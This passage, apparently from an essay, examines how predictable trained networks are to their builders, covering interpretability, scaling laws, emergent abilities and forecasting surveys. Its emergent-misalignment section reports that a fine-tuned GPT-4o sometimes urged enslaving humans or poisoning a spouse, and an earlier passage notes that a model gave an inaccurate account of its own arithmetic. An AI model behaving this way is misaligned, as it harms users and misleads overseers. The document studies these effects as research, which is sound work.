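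The researchers found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", and the finished line ended with that word. When they removed the part that represented "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in a representation of "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but did not rhyme. These changes altered both the ending and the words leading up to it, which is evidence that the representation influenced the writing rather than merely accompanying it.

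The researchers were unusually direct about what they had expected, and they found the opposite, which makes it less likely that they saw what they wanted to see. But Anthropic published the statement together with the result, so it is a recollection and not a recorded forecast. The company also stands to benefit from striking findings about its product. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported that the finding went against conventional wisdom among at least some people, which suggests that others shared the researchers' expectation.

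There was less reason for that expectation than for expecting the Los Alamos string to share out its energy. A training rule that scores one word at a time does not imply that the network represents only one word at a time. A poet who means to end on "rabbit" chooses earlier words that lead up to it, so those words contain clues to the ending. A network that represents likely endings in advance should therefore be better at predicting the words in between. This makes the result less mysterious in hindsight, but confirming the explanation would require showing that learning from such text produced the representation.

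The finding is closer to what Parke calls a hidden mechanism than to a new ability. People already knew that Claude could write couplets, but how it did so surprised them. Nobody programmed the representation of "rabbit", so in that respect a language model is more like McClintock's maize than Sugarscape's programmed agents. Its builders can, however, read every weight and repeat a run exactly.

The same work also examined how the model does addition. Asked for 36 + 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combined the results. But when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, a model's account of its method is poor evidence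 of how it actually works, and a builder who relied on such accounts would miss some surprises.

Anthropic's explanations are much less complete than the one for modular addition. The company says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. A person needs several hours to trace a prompt of a few dozen words. The "rabbit" experiment supports the claim that the model prepared that rhyme, since the intervention changed the line as predicted, but it does not show how often the model does this or how far ahead it can prepare. Morgan's builder could in principle trace the mechanism back to the training data, but nobody has yet done this for the rhyme.

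## How surprising trained networks are when forecasts are recorded first

Nearly every report of a builder's surprise, including Anthropic's statement about Claude's rhymes, dates from after the result. Forecasts recorded beforehand don't have this weakness, and there are more of them for trained networks than for simulated strings or digital organisms. Large training runs are expensive, so developers want to know in advance what a run will achieve, and several organisations now collect predictions about AI and check them later.

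### What memory does to a forecast

Hindsight bias makes people feel that they knew an outcome all along. It also makes them misremember their own predictions as closer to the truth than they were, according to *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021). In an early demonstration, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would come of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the same people later tried to recall their predictions, their recollections had shifted towards what had happened.

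In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found a related effect for scientific results. People who learned how a first trial had turned out were more confident that later trials would go the same way than people who had only imagined that outcome. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication, which succeeded in 2021 with 608 participants and a moderate effect. The record is worse for Fischhoff's best-known experiment, from 1975, in which people judged how likely a historical outcome had been. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failed ones. So assuming that every remembered forecast is wrong, or guessing by how much, would be rash.

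The essay *Hindsight bias* argues that people need to write down their forecasts before they see the outcome. The test of a theory is how much probability it gave to what happened, and people tend to overstate that probability afterwards.

On this evidence, a builder who remembers being surprised may have been even more surprised at the time. But people also prefer to tell startling stories, which makes surprise look more common than it is. These errors have opposite effects, and no simple correction removes both.

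### The part that builders can predict

Engineers can accurately forecast a network's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe the scaling law behind these forecasts in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. When engineers increase network size, data and computing power together in the right proportions, the loss falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by roughly the same factor.

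Suppose three small training runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and end with losses of 4, 3.6 and 3.24. Each tenfold increase has multiplied the loss by 0.9. A run with 100,000 units, a thousand times the largest so far, should therefore end at 3.24 × 0.9³, or about 2.36. The trend can't continue forever, because even a perfect model couldn't predict some of what people write.

According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss shortly after the main training run began, without using any partial results from that run. Staff fitted a curve to smaller runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The prediction was accurate, so the builders, who had made the forecast themselves, were not surprised. But OpenAI published the forecast together with the outcome, and outsiders have only the company's word that the forecast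 came first.

Loss is predictable because it averages over an enormous number of guesses, and gains on some kinds of text offset delays on others. A coarse-grained description can be simpler than the cells beneath it for much the same reason. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and built such models, compare loss to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. An engineer can know that the loss will fall to 2.36 without knowing whether the network will be able to add.

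### Abilities that seem to arrive suddenly

Ganguli and colleagues give addition as one example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of three-digit sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect a large one to add.

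They give a similar example from Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. On a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25 per cent, every version with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30 per cent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60. In their less dramatic programming example, the share of generated programs that solved a problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when Google roughly doubled a model's size.

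In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Emergence is therefore a claim about forecasting, but the evidence was graphs drawn after the results were known. The graphs show that simple extrapolation would have failed, without showing what anyone had forecast.

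Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the network gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets credit with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
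|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Between the top two rows, the network gets much better at each symbol, but its score on whole answers rises by only 11 points. Between the bottom two, an improvement of just 0.05 per symbol raises that score by 25 points. Steady improvement therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the curves became much smoother. The researchers also made image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

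The same reasoning applies roughly to the three-digit sums. If every answer had four digits and the mistakes were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would mean getting about 32, 53 and 95 per cent of the digits right. That is still a large improvement, but the small models now appear to have learned something.

If accuracy per symbol improves smoothly, an engineer can extrapolate it and calculate when whole answers will start to come out right. This works even when partly correct answers have no value, as is often the case. A bookkeeper does not want a total with three correct digits out of four, so an all-or-nothing score measures what she cares about, but an engineer could still use the accuracy per digit to predict when that score will rise.

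She has to extrapolate per-symbol accuracy precisely, though, because the scoring rule magnifies small errors. If she expects 0.90 per symbol and the network reaches 0.95, she will predict a score of 35 per cent and the actual score will be 60 per cent.

Some jumps in performance remain even under scores that give partial credit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from research since 2023 that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. It cites 2024 work in which Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by training loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even when the score gave partial credit.

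Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that in many of the famous graphs, including those for arithmetic, the network had been improving all along and the surprise came from watching a score that didn't show it. But they found the smoother measures after the abilities had appeared, so their work doesn't show whether anyone could have chosen the right measure in advance. Testing that requires forecasts recorded before the results are known.

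### How well engineers predict task scores

Engineers usually predict the loss of a large model from small ones first, and then predict its score on a task from the loss. The second step assumes that the score follows a simple curve, typically a straight line once they have transformed the loss suitably.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores improve predictably as loss improves, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores did so smoothly on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the others, they got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise. The 39 per cent is the share of tasks that fit a certain kind of curve. It doesn't measure how many forecasts came true, and a forecaster who allowed for other curves might do well on some of the remaining tasks.

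They also found that small changes in procedure can alter the shape of the curve. On a test of common-sense questions, the scores of one research group's models rose and fell while those of another's followed a clean trend, although both groups had trained on the same collection of text. The groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of possible answers. Engineers therefore can't assume that a reliable trend in their own experiments will hold in someone else's.

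*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the simple curve with a neural network that learns to forecast other networks' scores from their scores so far and their loss on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked for families of models absent from its training data.

That is a real advance in prediction, but if most scores change slowly, a forecaster can have a low average error and still miss the one ability that appears suddenly, which is the kind of case that matters here. The method also needs earlier scores on the task, or at least a task that someone has thought to measure. And it predicts a score without explaining it, so an engineer who relied on it might stop being surprised by her networks without understanding them any better.

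The training data may be the most important thing for a forecaster to know. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a 2025 finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability when models share the same pretraining data, even if they differ in size and architecture.

### Emergent misalignment

All these forecasts start from a known task. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model may also have whole areas of competence that nobody discovers until someone happens to type in the right request, and the same is true of bad behaviour.

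In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research organisation, reported a case they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training the finished models further on a small set of examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws.

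As the team expected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code. They asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, and it answered 15. When they asked how well aligned it was with human values, it answered 40, so they tested it on other subjects. It refused to give a recipe for napalm. But when they asked harmless questions, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or advised a woman who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. Betley called this a "totally accidental finding".

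The answers were malicious 20 per cent of the time on one selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the rates differ because Betley's team picked the eight questions behind the higher figure after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour, but registered the 48 questions behind the lower figure beforehand. Recording a plan in advance therefore helped even though nobody had forecast the result, because it reduced the effect by more than two thirds and still left something to explain.

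Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They say it surprises people because the words that naturally describe the training, such as "producing insecure code", differ from the words that describe the result, such as "being generally evil". Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère based their test for emergence on almost exactly this gap between two languages.

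Wang and colleagues then looked for a description that would connect the two. They separated the model's internal activity into millions of recurring patterns and found one associated with toxic characters in its training text. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions made such answers less common. On their account, the insecure code had made the model more likely to answer as a kind of character it had already learned to imitate.

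Later work has made the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that the misalignment appeared late. By stopping the fine-tuning early, they avoided the misalignment while keeping, on average, 93 per cent of what the model had learned about the task.

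*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an artefact in work on reversing the effect. A handful of good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, claim that emergent misalignment is an expected kind of generalisation. They ran an ordinary model on the fine-tuning examples and on 822 test questions, recorded its internal activity for each, and used this to measure how far each question was from the average training example. They looked at the fine-tuned models only after taking these measurements. Questions closer to the training examples got more malicious answers.

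Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning it was close to zero. Rewriting some of the training data so that advice looked like code, or code like advice, changed the format but not the content, and reduced misalignment by about half on average.

Engineers can use these results to decide which questions to worry about, but the results are weaker than a forecast. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of neighbouring questions before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the variation between individual answers. They also chose the network layer with the strongest correlation, which they could do only after seeing the outcomes. Above all, they measured malice because Betley's team had already found it. Their method could have ranked the questions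 in 2024, but only if someone had already suspected that training on insecure code might produce a model that recommends poisoning people.

Li and colleagues also reject the character explanation, because a model merely instructed to play an evil persona shows no such dependence on distance. Both sides still agree that the cause lies in how the model had come to represent its training text. The fine-tuning code does not explain why flawed programs would be connected to poisoned muffins. That connection came from data that no builder had read in full, so this case is closer to an experimental discovery than the case of Ofria's evasive organisms.

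### What the forecasting panels got wrong

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey in which AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) give numerical forecasts of future events. One question in late 2025 was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best AI score would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

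The institute concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But this one question is thin evidence because, as a reader noted in a comment below the post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each. The forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two problems, so it was off by about three.

A program with a 14 per cent chance of solving each problem would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation but not an absurd one, especially because the record goes to the best of many models. Other evidence supports the institute. In an earlier study, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

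A different survey found better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025. The respondents, recruited mainly through posts on X and a monthly AI newsletter, tended to expect fast progress.

| Test | Median forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
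| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about two tests, too optimistic about one and too cautious about two. The FrontierMath result is especially striking because the best score was only 2 per cent when the survey opened, though OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24 per cent before the survey closed. The table is evidence that progress in trained networks does not always take people by surprise.

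The 14 per cent for LiveCodeBench Pro was a predicted score, not a probability, so it has no surprisal. Epoch AI also asked forecasters in its survey for some probabilities, including the chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave this a 30 per cent chance, and it happened. The surprisal was −log₂ 0.3, or about 1.74 bits, compared with 2 bits for two coin tosses both landing heads.

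The forecasters did better on two similar questions. They gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for computer security and a 65 per cent chance that it would do so for autonomy. Both happened, with surprisals of 0.74 and 0.62 bits. The total for the three questions is 3.1 bits. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 3 bits, so the survey's median did no better than that. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and the outcomes depended partly on how OpenAI chose to classify its own models.

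Such panels consist mostly of people who don't build the models, so their errors are poor evidence of what builders expect. The two groups' expectations may differ a good deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about. A score that surprised the median expert may therefore have been roughly what the company had planned for.

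Dated forecasts of particular abilities help show whether a model surprised its builders. The GPT-4 report contains a small example. Before training finished, OpenAI's staff registered predictions of how well the model would do on a set of short programming problems. They left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. According to the report, some abilities also remained hard to predict. On one task, earlier models had got worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.
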